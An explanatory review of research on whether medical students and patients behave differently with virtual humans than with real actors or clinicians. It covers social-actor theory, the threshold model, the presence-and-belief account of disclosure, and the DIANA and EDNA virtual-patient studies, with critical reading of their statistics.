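# Do people behave differently with a virtual human than with a real clinician or patient?

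## What is compared, and why behaviour might differ

A virtual human is a computer-generated character with a face or body that holds a conversation with a person. Chattopadhyay, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems*, distinguish virtual humans from chatbots and smart speakers, which have no visible form, by their humanlike appearance and use of nonverbal cues. In health care, virtual humans play either the patient or the interviewer. A medical student might ask a virtual patient projected on a wall where it hurts and when the pain began, and try to offer comfort if the patient sounds frightened. A real patient might answer questions about mood, sleep or drinking from an animated interviewer that nods at the answers.

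In both scenes a character has replaced a real person, and researchers have asked whether the remaining human behaves differently. In the first scene that human is a trainee talking to a virtual patient, and in the second it is a patient talking to a virtual interviewer. The trainee has a skill to practise, often an instructor to satisfy, and nothing private to reveal, whereas the patient has real symptoms and perhaps something to hide. Researchers usually compare the virtual patient with a standardized patient, as in the experiments of Raij and colleagues. A standardized patient is an actor who is not ill but portrays a medical condition in the same way for every student.

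The distinction between virtual patients and virtual interviewers matters because the same reaction can be harmful in training but useful in interviews. If people care less about what a computer character thinks of them or feels, students will offer a virtual patient less comfort, which is poor practice for the ward, but patients may tell a virtual interviewer what they would keep from a doctor. A finding that students are cold towards virtual patients is therefore weak evidence about whether patients will open up to virtual interviewers, and vice versa.

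### Outcomes and how researchers measure them

Self-disclosure means revealing personal information, such as one's thoughts, feelings and experiences. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. Researchers can count the words or personal facts in a transcript, have coders rate how intimate the answers are, or ask people how willing they felt to talk. Some studies instead measure barriers to disclosure. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues name two in *It's Only a Computer* (2014): fear of self-disclosure, which makes patients hold back because they expect a bad opinion, and impression management, which makes them select and shape their answers to look good. A questionnaire about fear doesn't directly measure what someone told the interviewer.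 A long answer also may not be true, and checking it requires a source outside the conversation, such as a medical record.

Gratch and colleagues describe rapport as the harmony, synchrony and flow that people feel during a conversation. Participants rate it afterwards, or researchers infer it from smiles, nods, mirrored posture and smooth turn-taking.

Perceived empathy is how far a person feels, or an observer judges, that the other party understands and cares. When the patient is virtual, it refers to the empathy the student shows, which an observer can score from a recording. When the interviewer is virtual, it refers to the empathy the patient senses, which the patient has to report.

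Different measures can give different results within a single study. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) had people talk to a computer that played prerecorded speech, and led them to think the interviewer was either a person or an artificial intelligence. According to the summary in *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012), participants smiled more and filled more silences when they believed the interviewer was human, but their ratings of the interviewer and of their own emotional state did not differ.

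### What each comparison can isolate

The obvious experiment gives one group a virtual human and another group a real clinician or patient. It shows what would happen if a school or clinic replaced real people with virtual ones. It is much less useful for explaining the result, because many things change at once: the face, the voice, the quality of the conversation, the physical presence of another person, and participants' knowledge of whether that person is real.

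To narrow this down, Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which the human and the artificial partner played the same role, performed equally well, and differed only in voice and appearance. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by the typical spread, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a negative value here means the artificial partner scored lower. People liked artificial partners less than human ones when the two looked different (g = −0.54), but hardly less when they looked alike (g = −0.06, not statistically significant). Some of people's apparent reaction to a machine may therefore be a reaction to its appearance.

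Equal scores with a real and a virtual person are also ambiguous unless the experiment has a third group that meets nobody. *Effects of Virtual Human Presence on Task Performance*, by Zanbaka, Ulinski and colleagues, reports a study of social inhibition, the tendency to do worse at an unfamiliar task when somebody is watching. Students judged letter patterns or sorted numbers alone, near a real woman, or near a projected virtual woman who coughed, yawned and shifted in her chair. Average accuracy was 75% with the real observer and 73% with the virtual one. Men learned the new task equally often in all three conditions, so for them the similar scores show only that neither observer had any effect. Women did worse at the new task with either observer than alone, but that result rests on two of the five blocks of trials and on groups of six or seven women, and the audience effect across all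 participants was not significant.

To test whether believing that a character is a machine affects behaviour by itself, researchers keep the character constant and change only what people believe about it. Researchers call a character that represents a real person an *avatar* and one that runs on a program an *agent*. Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, define both by what the user believes, which an experimenter can manipulate. The standard tool is the Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person operates a character that may appear automatic. If the experimenter tells half the participants about the operator and the rest that they are talking to an artificial intelligence, a difference between the two groups comes from belief. Using SimSensei, an animated health interviewer, Gratch and colleagues independently varied who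 actually controlled the character and who participants thought controlled it.

This design works only if people accept the story, so a careful experimenter asks them afterwards who they think was in control. It also leaves open whom they have in mind when they hear the word "computer". Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, studied this by giving all participants the same interaction but telling some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. A patient who is told that a system is automated may still picture a programmer, or a doctor reading the transcript next week, and so still have a human audience in mind.

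Comparing a virtual human with a questionnaire or text chat measures what the face, voice and conversation add when no human is present in either case. A text chat with the same questions in the same order comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the character. A paper form also removes turn-taking and lets the patient look ahead, so any difference in behaviour has more possible causes.

Some studies ask people to imagine a conversation instead of having one, and their results differ from those of studies with live interaction. Zhou and colleagues pooled ratings of "relational qualities", which include rapport, empathy, interactivity and customer orientation. Artificial partners scored well below humans in the five studies that used written descriptions (g = −0.71), but in the twelve with live interaction the difference was 0.08 and not significant. People's expectations of a machine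 therefore seem to be a poor guide to how they experience one.

### Computers as social actors

The oldest relevant theory, which Clifford Nass and colleagues called "computers are social actors", predicts that replacing a real person with a virtual one should make little difference. It holds that people apply the social rules for dealing with people to computers too. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation* (1996), extended the claim to television and other media. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, so social signals from a machine trigger the same reactions. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call these reactions mindless, meaning that people apply the rules without considering whether they fit. On this view, people do not need to think that the machine is human or has feelings, and Nass and Moon argue that such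 a conscious belief cannot explain their results.

The best-known evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness. It was based on the fact that people give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person's performance. Students worked through 20 facts about American culture on a computer and took a test on them. The program then scored the test and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. With ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if students were being polite to the computer that had taught them.

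Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants at a Dutch university. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. The original researchers had also found that ratings varied less on the same machine, and took this as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar did not find this difference either, and attributes the original results to novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mail, so a computer that behaved socially was strange to them. Heyselaar argues that people stop treating a technology as a social partner once it becomes ordinary, and that this will also happen with chatbots and virtual humans.

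The replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but the explanation for the failure is less certain. Heyselaar sorted earlier successes and failures by how novel each technology was at the time, but did so after the results were known, which makes it easy to find a pattern that fits. The original study had only ten people per group, so it may also have overstated the effect. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share data. Both new averages are consistent with this, since they are near the original "polite" score of 5.6 and well above 4.5, but comparing scores from studies 30 years apart provides only weak evidence.

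Heyselaar followed the original design and did not use a face, a voice or the word "I", so this experiment also differs from an encounter with a virtual human. Appel and colleagues describe a closer test with an animated agent called MAX. People judged MAX more favourably when MAX asked for their opinion than when they gave it on a paper questionnaire. That fits the theory, but the change from screen to paper, rather than politeness, could explain the difference. Heyselaar left out the original study's paper condition for that reason.

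Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the theory still holds. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the desktop result but expects the theory to hold for language models, because they are new and give richer social cues. It does not test this expectation. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, also treat the core assumption as valid and desktop computers as a possible exception. By contrast, *One size fits all?* found that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to robots.

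*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a middle position, that experienced users develop separate habits for machines. They would still react automatically, but not in the same way as they react to people. Work by Lazebnik and colleagues, cited in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), suggests this too, since it found that politeness declines faster during interactions with AI than between humans. If politeness does decline this way, a ten-minute laboratory session could miss a difference that would appear by the end of an hour.

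### The threshold model

Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed a theory in 2002 that gives belief a much larger role. In the later statement by Blascovich and Beall, a virtual character's social influence depends first on how far the user attributes a mind to it, which is highest for an avatar, and on its communicative realism, or how recognisably human its signals are. The two can substitute for each other. When their combination passes a threshold, the user feels engaged with another being and social influence begins. A character that the user takes for a real person needs very little realism to pass the threshold, but a known computer program needs nearly perfect realism, at least when the matter is important to the user.

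Realism here depends mostly on movement, including nods, gaze and facial expression, and then on having the body parts needed for those movements. Photographic detail serves only to convey who the character is. By this standard, a cartoonish interviewer who nods at the right moments is more realistic than a photorealistic one who stares.

Two more factors limit the claim: how deliberate the reaction is, and how much the situation touches the user's own goals, which is called self-relevance. People flinch at a virtual punch whether a person or a program controls it, and they keep a proper distance from characters they know to be programs, so believing that a character is human should not affect reflexes of this kind. On self-relevance, Blascovich and Beall contrast chatting about the weather with falling in love, and hold that a known program needs more realism as the situation becomes more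 personal. A conversation about one's own health is presumably among the more personal situations. A student's practice interview is harder to place, because the grade may matter to the student even though the patient's fate does not.

The model predicts how strong social influence will be. It does not predict whether people will disclose more or less, because a listener with little social influence is both less comforting and less embarrassing.

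Evidence for the role of belief is patchy. Hoyt and colleagues found that people did worse at a new task in front of two avatars but not in front of two agents, as the model predicts. But Zanbaka and colleagues point out that research assistants were physically in the room in the avatar condition, so their presence could explain the result, rather than beliefs about the characters on the display. Nass's group found an exception to its own theory in a study of humour, where people reacted socially to a computer but more strongly to a supposed human on a text line. The group conceded that socialness might be a matter of degree.

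Appel and colleagues tested the two theories against each other. Participants answered three personal questions of increasing intimacy, presented either in a text window or by the Rapport Agent, a virtual woman who nodded and shifted posture in response to the speaker's voice and movements. Half the participants thought another participant was asking and half thought an artificial intelligence was, but an experimenter next door triggered every question. The virtual woman produced a stronger sense of mutual awareness, a more favourable judgement and more attention than the text did. Belief changed only one outcome. People felt more social presence, the sense of a real partner being there, when they thought the partner was human. These results favour social cues over belief. However, the comparison was uneven, because replacing bare text with a talking, nodding woman is a much larger change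 than altering a sentence of instruction.

### Presence, belief and rapport

Gratch and colleagues ask what makes it hard for patients to answer honestly. They distinguish two effects of a human listener: *mere presence*, the effect of having another person in the room, and *mere belief*, the effect of thinking that somebody is observing and judging the answers at that moment. Survey research shows that removing either one can make people more open, even when the other remains. People who communicate by computer from separate rooms disclose more than people who sit face to face, although they know that a human is reading. Turner and colleagues kept the interviewer in the room but had respondents write their answers on a sheet that went into a sealed envelope. Respondents knew that somebody would eventually read the sheet, but they answered more honestly because nobody was judging them while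 they wrote.

A questionnaire that patients fill in alone removes both pressures, and people report more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on such forms than they do to an interviewer. But the form also removes rapport, which encourages people to talk. The argument for a virtual interviewer is that it might keep the rapport without a human audience. With a clinician, patients have a human present, believe that a human is listening, and can build rapport. A virtual character with a known human operator removes the human presence, and one that patients think is automatic also removes the belief that a human is listening. Gratch and colleagues argue that removing this belief is enough to reduce fear and impression management, and that it should make no difference whether a hidden human is at the controls.

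The argument assumes that people warm to a virtual human's nods and smiles as they would to a person's, but don't mind its opinion of them. Social-actor theory supports the first assumption but gives no reason to expect the second. The threshold model suggests how both could be true. Warming to a nod may be largely automatic and not depend on whether people believe the character is human, while worry about reputation is more deliberate and depends on there being a mind to form an opinion. The weak point is whether rapport with a known machine is that automatic. The account also concerns only judgement in the moment, so it gives less reason to expect people to worry less about being judged when the transcript goes straight to their own doctor.

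The pooled evidence does not settle which theory is right. Across nine studies, Zhou and colleagues found practically no difference in self-disclosure between human and artificial partners (g = 0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21). The social-actor theory predicts this result, but it could also arise if a gain from privacy cancelled out a loss of rapport. Only three studies measured rapport, and the confidence interval (−0.88 to 1.23) was too wide to support any conclusion. The clearest difference was in prosocial behaviour (voluntary acts that help somebody else), which was markedly lower towards artificial partners (g = −0.65). Much of that evidence comes from tasks such as sharing money in economic games. Still, it is more relevant to students with virtual patients than to patients with virtual interviewers, because comforting somebody, unlike confiding in them, is a prosocial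 act.

None of the studies in that meta-analysis used generative AI. Most of the artificial partners followed rules, relied on older machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and most participants met them once. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) identifies a similar limitation in the social-actor experiments, which typically paired people with a fixed-rule computer for a single session, whereas current chatbots remember users and adapt to them. The theories predict different effects for language-model agents. More social cues should strengthen people's reactions if Nass and Moon are right, while familiarity should gradually weaken them if Heyselaar is right. The threshold model emphasises visible movement, so it offers little basis for predicting reactions to a character whose main improvement is in what it says.

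Only Gratch and colleagues framed their predictions for health interviews. The other rows below extend general theories to the two roles.

| Account | Student meets a virtual patient instead of an actor | Patient meets a virtual interviewer instead of a clinician | Same character, believed to be a computer instead of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Similar empathy, given enough social cues | Similar rapport and disclosure, and a similar wish to look good | Little or no difference |
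| The same theory with Heyselaar's novelty limit | Similar at first, cooler as virtual patients become ordinary | Similar at first, less social with familiarity | A gap that opens as the novelty wears off |
| Threshold model | Same automatic reactions, less deliberate empathy unless realism is very high | Same automatic reactions, weaker social influence; direction of disclosure left open | Weaker influence from the believed computer, except on automatic reactions |
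| Presence, belief and rapport | No prediction | More disclosure, if rapport survives | Less fear of disclosure and less impression management with the believed computer |

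## Medical students interviewing a virtual patient and an actor

In the mid-2000s, a group at the University of Florida and the Medical College of Georgia built a virtual patient called DIANA and had students interview either DIANA or an actor playing a patient with the same complaint. The group counted the questions students asked and also looked at how they treated the patient. The results of the two measures differed on whether students behaved the same way with DIANA as with the actor.

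### How DIANA worked

DIANA (Digital Animated Avatar) was a virtual young woman with appendicitis. A projector cast her life-size image onto the wall of a real examination room, and the virtual room behind her looked like a continuation of the real one. A virtual instructor called VIC explained how to talk to the system, then left to give the student and patient some privacy. After an interview of up to ten minutes, VIC returned and asked for a diagnosis. *The use of virtual patients to teach medical students history taking* (Stevens, Hernandez and colleagues, 2006) reports that the equipment cost under $7,000 and consisted of two networked computers, a projector, two webcams, a tablet and a microphone.

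Students spent about ten minutes training a commercial speech-recognition program on their voice, then spoke aloud to the virtual patient. The program turned each utterance into text, and a second program compared the text with a list of stored questions. It scored each stored question by how badly it fitted the text, and accepted the one with the lowest score only if that score was below a threshold (Lok, Ferdig and colleagues, 2006, *Applying virtual reality in medical communication education*). Several questions could lead to the same reply, so "Are you nauseous?" and "Have you been vomiting?" both made DIANA say that she had felt sick to her stomach. When no question matched, a message in the corner of the screen prompted the student to rephrase.

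The cameras followed markers on the student's head and hand. The software used the head position to redraw the room from the student's viewpoint and to keep DIANA's eyes on the student. It used the hand marker to estimate where the student was pointing, so the student could ask questions such as "Does it hurt here?"

In Stevens and colleagues' pilot with 20 students, the system initially recognised about 60% of questions. About 21% of questions had no scripted answer, and another 9% failed because of their wording. For example, the system recognised "Have you had a fever?" but not "Are you feeling feverish?" Pronouns and summaries of what the patient had already said caused some of the other failures. Expressions of sympathy also caused failures, because the software treated every input as a question. A student who told DIANA "I understand how this can be scary for you" was likely to get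 no sensible reply. The researchers watched recordings of students with actors, added the missing questions to the script, and raised recognition above 90% in later interviews.

The software handled each question separately and kept no record of the conversation, which a longer script couldn't fix. If DIANA mentioned eating a sandwich, a student had to ask "What time did you eat the sandwich?" rather than just "What time?" Abdominal pain suited this design because much of the interview is a standard list of questions, which is less true of the psychiatric complaints that Patrick Kenny's group gave its virtual patients. Even so, *Teaching Communication Skills with Virtual Humans* (Lok, 2006) reports that the system served beginners better than practising clinicians, whose more conversational style it could not follow. A student who asked follow-up questions, summarised and offered some comfort,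 as good interviewers ordinarily do, got worse answers from DIANA than one who read out a checklist.

### The first comparison with an actor

*Interpersonal Scenarios* (Raij, Johnsen and colleagues, 2006) compared 16 students who interviewed the virtual patient DIANA with 8 who interviewed Maria, the standardized patient on whom the designers had based DIANA's appearance and answers. Students tried to draw out twelve critical facts, such as when the pain began, and needed seven to pass. Medical experts scored video recordings of the interviews. The researchers also counted empathic acts and confirmatory phrases such as "OK" or "uh-huh".

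The table gives group averages. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of patient had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Actor (8 students) | DIANA (16 students) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical facts elicited, out of 12, scored by experts | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.37 |
| Confirmatory phrases | 20 | 3.5 | below 0.001 |
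| Empathic acts | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| "Worthwhile educational learning experience" (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.96 |
| Would use as a practice tool (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.019 |
| Patient made appropriate eye contact (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.61 |
| Patient communicated how she felt (1–5) | 4.8 | 3.6 | 0.005 |
| Overall impression (1–10) | 9.5 | 6.6 | below 0.001 |

Raij and colleagues concluded that students exchanged much the same information with both patients and found the two interviews equally educational, but the students' manner differed. They fired direct questions at DIANA, sometimes pausing for a while to think of the next one, and their sympathy for her sounded rehearsed. They spoke softly when comforting the actor, and a few rested a hand on her leg or on the edge of the bed. One student, who described normally being very engaged with patients, found the encounter with DIANA "very cold and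 artificial".

The largest difference is in confirmatory phrases, at nearly four times the typical spread between students. Students had a practical reason to stop saying "OK" to DIANA, so the difference does not necessarily show indifference to a machine. With a person, the word shows that the listener has understood and is about to move on, but DIANA's software did not use that signal. Students also learned quickly that silence had no effect. One remarked that a real patient may fill a pause with something useful, but "with the system, when you're quiet, she's quiet." Raij and colleagues describe the students as adapting to the virtual patient's limitations, and add that students tolerated this blunt style because they knew DIANA would not be bothered by it. Counting phrases can't separate these two reasons, and only the second concerns how people regard a virtual human.

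The averages for empathy, 1.3 and 2.2 acts, differ by about three-quarters of the typical spread (d ≈ 0.75), which most researchers would call a medium to large gap. Raij and colleagues call the results "similar", but they use that word for any comparison in which they found no significant difference. Their p-value of 0.44 is also hard to reconcile with the published averages and spreads, which give roughly 0.1 in a standard t-test. That is still not significant, but it looks more like a difference that a small study failed to confirm than like no difference.

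Part of the gap may also arise because students couldn't touch DIANA, who was projected on a wall. Raij and colleagues list touching the patient among the empathic acts. But Lok and colleagues describe the same averages as counts of verbal empathy, in which case the inability to touch her would matter less. Both patients also explicitly invited empathy about two minutes into the conversation by saying, "I'm scared, can you help me?" According to Lok, equal shares of students responded to DIANA and to the actor with some empathy, but those with the actor did so more often and in more depth.

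One student said that interviewing DIANA, the virtual patient, was "a lot less pressure than a real person" because there was no need to worry about looking natural and confident. A similar argument is made for virtual interviewers, but for a student the lack of pressure can be a drawback as well as an advantage, since looking natural to the patient is part of the skill.

### Why the scores do not show equivalence

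Students from Georgia did all the DIANA interviews, and students from Florida did all the actor interviews. Any difference between the two schools in teaching or admissions would look like an effect of the patient. The Florida students were all in their second year of medicine and had interviewed an average of 16 standardized patients, compared with four for the Georgia students. Seven of the 16 Georgia students were training as physician assistants. More practised students probably ask better questions and comfort patients more easily, so the imbalance could have made DIANA look worse than she was. It could also have affected the ratings, because beginners know less about what a good practice interview feels like.

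The groups were also too small to show that the scores were equal, because a study of this size could easily miss a difference. To show equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) falls within that limit. Raij and colleagues ran such tests, and none showed equivalence. Calculated from their averages and spreads, the 95% interval for the expert score runs from about one fact more with DIANA to about two and a half fewer. Losing two and a half facts would matter a good deal, since a pass is seven out of twelve.

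There may have been fewer recordings than the table implies. The experts passed 36% of the DIANA group and credited 45% with asking about sexual activity. Those percentages, and the spreads beside them, match 4 and 5 students out of 11, but no whole number of students out of 16.

The overall impression scores, 6.6 for DIANA and 9.5 for the actor, also need careful interpretation. From interviews afterwards, Raij and colleagues concluded that students who met DIANA had judged how human she was, whereas those who met the actor had judged how well she imitated a patient. The researchers therefore recommend narrow questions, such as those about eye contact or the naturalness of answers, over broad ones about realism. DIANA still scored lower on some narrow questions, notably whether the patient seemed to listen (3.5 against 4.5).

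Raij and colleagues called their results preliminary. Lok and colleagues, summarising the experiment the same year, described it as a large controlled study and their most convincing evidence that virtual patients could be similarly effective. "Preliminary" is the right description, because the experiment had only 24 students, divided by university. A heading in Lok's own article is blunter, stating that virtual humans in a constrained scenario like this one "barely" work.

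### Did students avoid asking about sex?

Of the twelve critical facts, whether the patient is sexually active is the most awkward to ask about, so it is a natural place to look for a difference in embarrassment. The two sets of graders who scored this item disagreed.

The experts who watched the recordings judged that 54% of students obtained the answer from the actor and 45% from DIANA, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). The gap was much larger in the patients' own records. The actor noted that 88% of her interviewers had obtained the answer, while DIANA's automatic log showed 44% (p = 0.042).

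For DIANA, the log matches the experts' judgments almost exactly. But in the actor's eight interviews, she credited far more students than the experts did. She filled in her checklist after each interview, so she may have remembered giving answers that she hadn't. The experts may also have missed some answers, because she played a woman in severe pain and spoke in a low, raspy voice. Raij and colleagues don't settle the matter, though they think real differences were likely on this item and on two others where the patients' records diverged.

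Those other two items differed in opposite directions. All of DIANA's interviewers learned the location and progression of the pain, compared with a quarter of the actor's. Only a quarter learned that DIANA was nauseated, compared with 88% for the actor. Raij and colleagues suggest that nothing prompted students to ask DIANA about nausea because she did not look pale or about to vomit. Because the patient's appearance also affected what students asked, it is hard to treat any single item as a measure of embarrassment. Twelve separate tests will also quite often produce at least one p-value as low as 0.042 by chance.

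Neither set of grades supports the idea that students find it easier to bring up sex with a virtual patient. If the actor's checklist is right, they brought it up half as often with the virtual patient as with the actor.

### Larger groups and unblinded raters

*Comparing interpersonal interactions with a virtual human* (Raij, Johnsen and colleagues, 2007), from the same team, describes two studies. In Study I, with 24 students, the researchers reached the conclusion already described, that students got the same information from the virtual patient as from the actor but were less engaged and less sincere with her. They thought DIANA's limited expressiveness was the likely cause. Study II had 58 students and new measures of behaviour. Students' nonverbal behaviour appeared to convey less interest in the virtual patient and a poorer attitude towards her. However, some of the subjective measures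 contradicted one another, and the researchers concluded that future work needed objective, physical measurements. Observers infer interest and attitude from posture, face and voice, and two observers can draw different conclusions from the same recording. A sensor that records how far a student leans forward avoids that problem, but researchers still have to interpret the movement.

In *Do Medical Students Respond Empathetically to a Virtual Patient?*, Deladisma and colleagues (2007) compared 51 students who met a virtual patient with 33 who met an actor. Raters gave the students an average empathy score of 2.16 with the virtual patient and 2.75 with the actor. The average scores for how far students leaned towards the patient were 1.93 and 2.97. Eye contact did not differ between the groups.

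Dividing each gap by the spread in the results table gives d ≈ 0.7 for empathy and d ≈ 1.4 for body lean. If scores are normally distributed, an empathy d of 0.7 means that the average student facing the virtual patient would score below about three-quarters of the students facing the actor. The 95% interval for the empathy estimate is wide, roughly 0.25 to 1.15, but excludes zero. The estimate is close to those from other settings. The 2006 count of empathic acts gave about 0.75, and Zhou and colleagues found a deficit of 0.65 in helpful behaviour towards artificial partners generally.

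The raters knew whether each student was facing the virtual patient or the actor. A rater who expects people to be colder towards a projection may see coldness in an ambiguous pause, and such an expectation can shift ratings of empathy. Filming only the student and removing the patient's voice could have blinded the raters better, although a student's choppy questions might still have revealed that the patient was virtual.

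Body lean is easier to judge than empathy, and the gap in lean is twice as large, so rater bias is less likely to explain it. The physical set-up is a more likely explanation. In the 2006 study, students sat in a chair facing a wall, whereas the actor lay on a table in the same room and spoke so quietly that a listener might well have had to move closer. If the later interviews had the same arrangement, students did some of the leaning to hear the actor.

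Deladisma and colleagues report the difference in anxiety scores in opposite directions in their abstract and results table, so a reader can't tell from the published scores which patient made students more anxious.

Students made as much eye contact with DIANA, whose eyes followed them, as with the actor, but they showed her less empathy, comforting her less. This fits the threshold model's split between automatic and deliberate reactions. However, the software responded to comfort with silence or a mismatched answer, which could have discouraged anyone, whatever they believed about her mind. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations because it replaced the whole patient rather than changing one feature at a time.

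These papers are also not independent confirmations of one another. Study I in the 2007 article is almost certainly the 2006 experiment, since the number of students and the findings are the same. In 2006 Raij and colleagues also mentioned having already run further interviews, 66 with the virtual patient and 33 with an actor. Deladisma and colleagues, who belonged to the same team, had exactly 33 students in their actor group. Study II probably also drew on this pool. It is unclear how many students appear in more than one paper, but the safest reading is that one research group studied overlapping sets of students and found less warmth towards one virtual patient.

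### What a correlation of 0.49 means

The group also wanted to know whether a virtual patient could be used to test students. Medical schools assess interviewing with the objective structured clinical examination, in which a student sees a standardized patient and receives a score. In *The validity of a virtual human experience for interpersonal skills education*, Johnsen, Raij and colleagues (2007) built a virtual version and had 33 second-year students take both exams as part of a required class. Testing every student with both kinds of patient avoided the problem of comparing students from different schools.

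Overall scores on the two examinations correlated at r = 0.49, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line. Johnsen and colleagues took this to mean that the skills students use with a virtual human "translate" to a real one.

The correlation of 0.49 shows only that students who did well with one patient tended to do well with the other. It doesn't show whether they behaved the same way with both, because subtracting a constant from everyone's score with one patient leaves the correlation unchanged. If three students scored 10, 8 and 6 with the actor and 6, 4 and 2 with the virtual patient, the correlation would be a perfect 1, though each of them did far worse with the virtual patient. Likewise, an entire class could be colder towards DIANA and keep the same order from warmest to coldest, so the correlation is compatible with the deficit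 in empathy that Deladisma and colleagues found and isn't evidence that the deficit was smaller.

A correlation of 0.49 is moderate, even as evidence about ranking. The two sets of scores share about 24% of their variation (0.49 squared). In a random pair of students, the one who scored higher with the virtual patient will also have scored higher with the actor about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. With only 33 students, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.18 to 0.71. This evidence is too weak to justify failing a student on the virtual interview. A single interview with an actor is also an imperfect measure of ability, so even scores with two different actors would not correlate perfectly. The correlation between those scores would be a more useful comparison than a perfect correlation.

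An overall score also mixes knowledge with manner. A student who has memorised the questions for abdominal pain will collect more facts from any patient, so the scores could correlate positively even if kindness towards DIANA were unrelated to kindness towards people. The word "translate" might also suggest that practice with the virtual patient improves later interviews with real ones. To test that, researchers would need to compare how students interview people after practising with the virtual patient with how other students do so without that practice.

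### Changing the display, the body and the replies

The Florida group and its collaborators changed several parts of the system to test whether any of them made students cooler towards DIANA. They started with her voice. Lok and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine students heard recorded speech and eight heard a synthetic voice. The two groups asked similar numbers of core questions (5.00 and 4.37 on average) and rated the voices as about equally natural. Raij and colleagues relied on this result when they pooled students who had heard different voices, but after comparing DIANA with the actor, they concluded that her voice had to become more expressive. The comparison between two versions of DIANA had not revealed that her even tone was a weakness, which was obvious next to a real woman portraying pain.

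*An Evaluation of Immersive Displays for Virtual Human Experiences* (Johnsen and Lok, 2008) compared two displays. Twenty-seven students interviewed EDNA, an older virtual patient who had found a lump in her breast. Thirteen wore a headset that surrounded them with the virtual room, and fourteen saw EDNA life-size on a large screen. At one point EDNA asked, "Could this be cancer?", and four observers rated the empathy of each student's answer from 1 to 7.

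Students who used the headset rated their own empathy higher than students who used the large screen did (an average of 5.15 against 3.64), but observers rated the two groups about the same (3.25 and 3.44). Self-ratings and observers' ratings were moderately related in the screen group (r = 0.46) and unrelated in the headset group. Johnsen and Lok suggest that the weight and novelty of the headset distracted students from the patient, so that some misjudged their own interviews. That is possible, but with 13 and 14 students in the groups, the two correlations are not reliably different from each other. A safer conclusion is that the display changed what students believed about their own empathy while their observed behaviour stayed about the same, so a study that relied on self-ratings would have reported an effect on empathy that observers did not find.

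Johnsen and Lok found that students' ratings of the virtual patient depended mainly on how well the system understood speech, which mattered more than the display. They put average speech accuracy in such interviews at about 60%, with some users reaching 90%, so students in the same experiment could have very different experiences of the patient.

Kotranza, Lok and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual Human + Tangible Interface = Mixed Reality Human*, represented the virtual patient EDNA's body with a plastic mannequin in a hospital gown, placed where she appeared to lie. They fitted it with a soft breast simulator containing pressure sensors. Eight physician-assistant students wearing headsets interviewed and examined her. If a student pressed on a tender spot, EDNA said "ouch" or "that hurts" and her expression changed.

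Seven students caused this reaction, and five of them responded with empathy, by apologising or making a remark such as a promise to be gentle. The students' skin conductance, which rises with surprise or arousal, also peaked after the patient cried out. Kotranza and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier study in which 27 students met EDNA without a body. More than 70% of those students gave no empathic answer to the question about cancer, and 20% ignored it. Kotranza and colleagues conclude that the body made students more socially engaged.

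That earlier study appears to be the display experiment, because the patient, the question and the numbers of men and women are the same. Johnsen and Lok count 19 of the 27 students as responding to the question. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a student can respond without comforting the patient, and the observers' average rating of a little over 3 out of 7 suggests that many did. But the comparison with the mannequin is weak, because hurting someone with one's own hand calls for an apology in a way that a question about a diagnosis does not. The students also came from different courses and performed different tasks. To isolate the effect of the body, researchers would need the same cry of pain from a patient whom students could not touch.

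Comforting touch gives a more direct comparison with human patients. Students touched the mannequin in ways the examination did not require, such as putting a hand on her shoulder, 1.4 times on average, compared with 1.8 times in 76 earlier interviews with human patients. Kotranza and colleagues had decided to treat a difference of up to one touch as unimportant. The confidence interval ran from 0.2 more touches with the mannequin to 1.1 fewer, so the result narrowly missed their standard for equivalence. Still, students evidently do touch a patient they can reach, even when her shoulder is hard plastic. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the empathy missing from the DIANA interviews was missing because students could not touch a patient projected on a wall.

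Students rated EDNA, the virtual patient, as less realistic with the mannequin (4.5 out of 10) than without it (6.0). Kotranza and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the spread printed beside the 4.5 is so wide that the difference would not be significant unless the spread is a misprint. They suggest that touch raises expectations. Five students lifted the mannequin's arm to examine the armpit, as they would with a real patient, and found rigid plastic.

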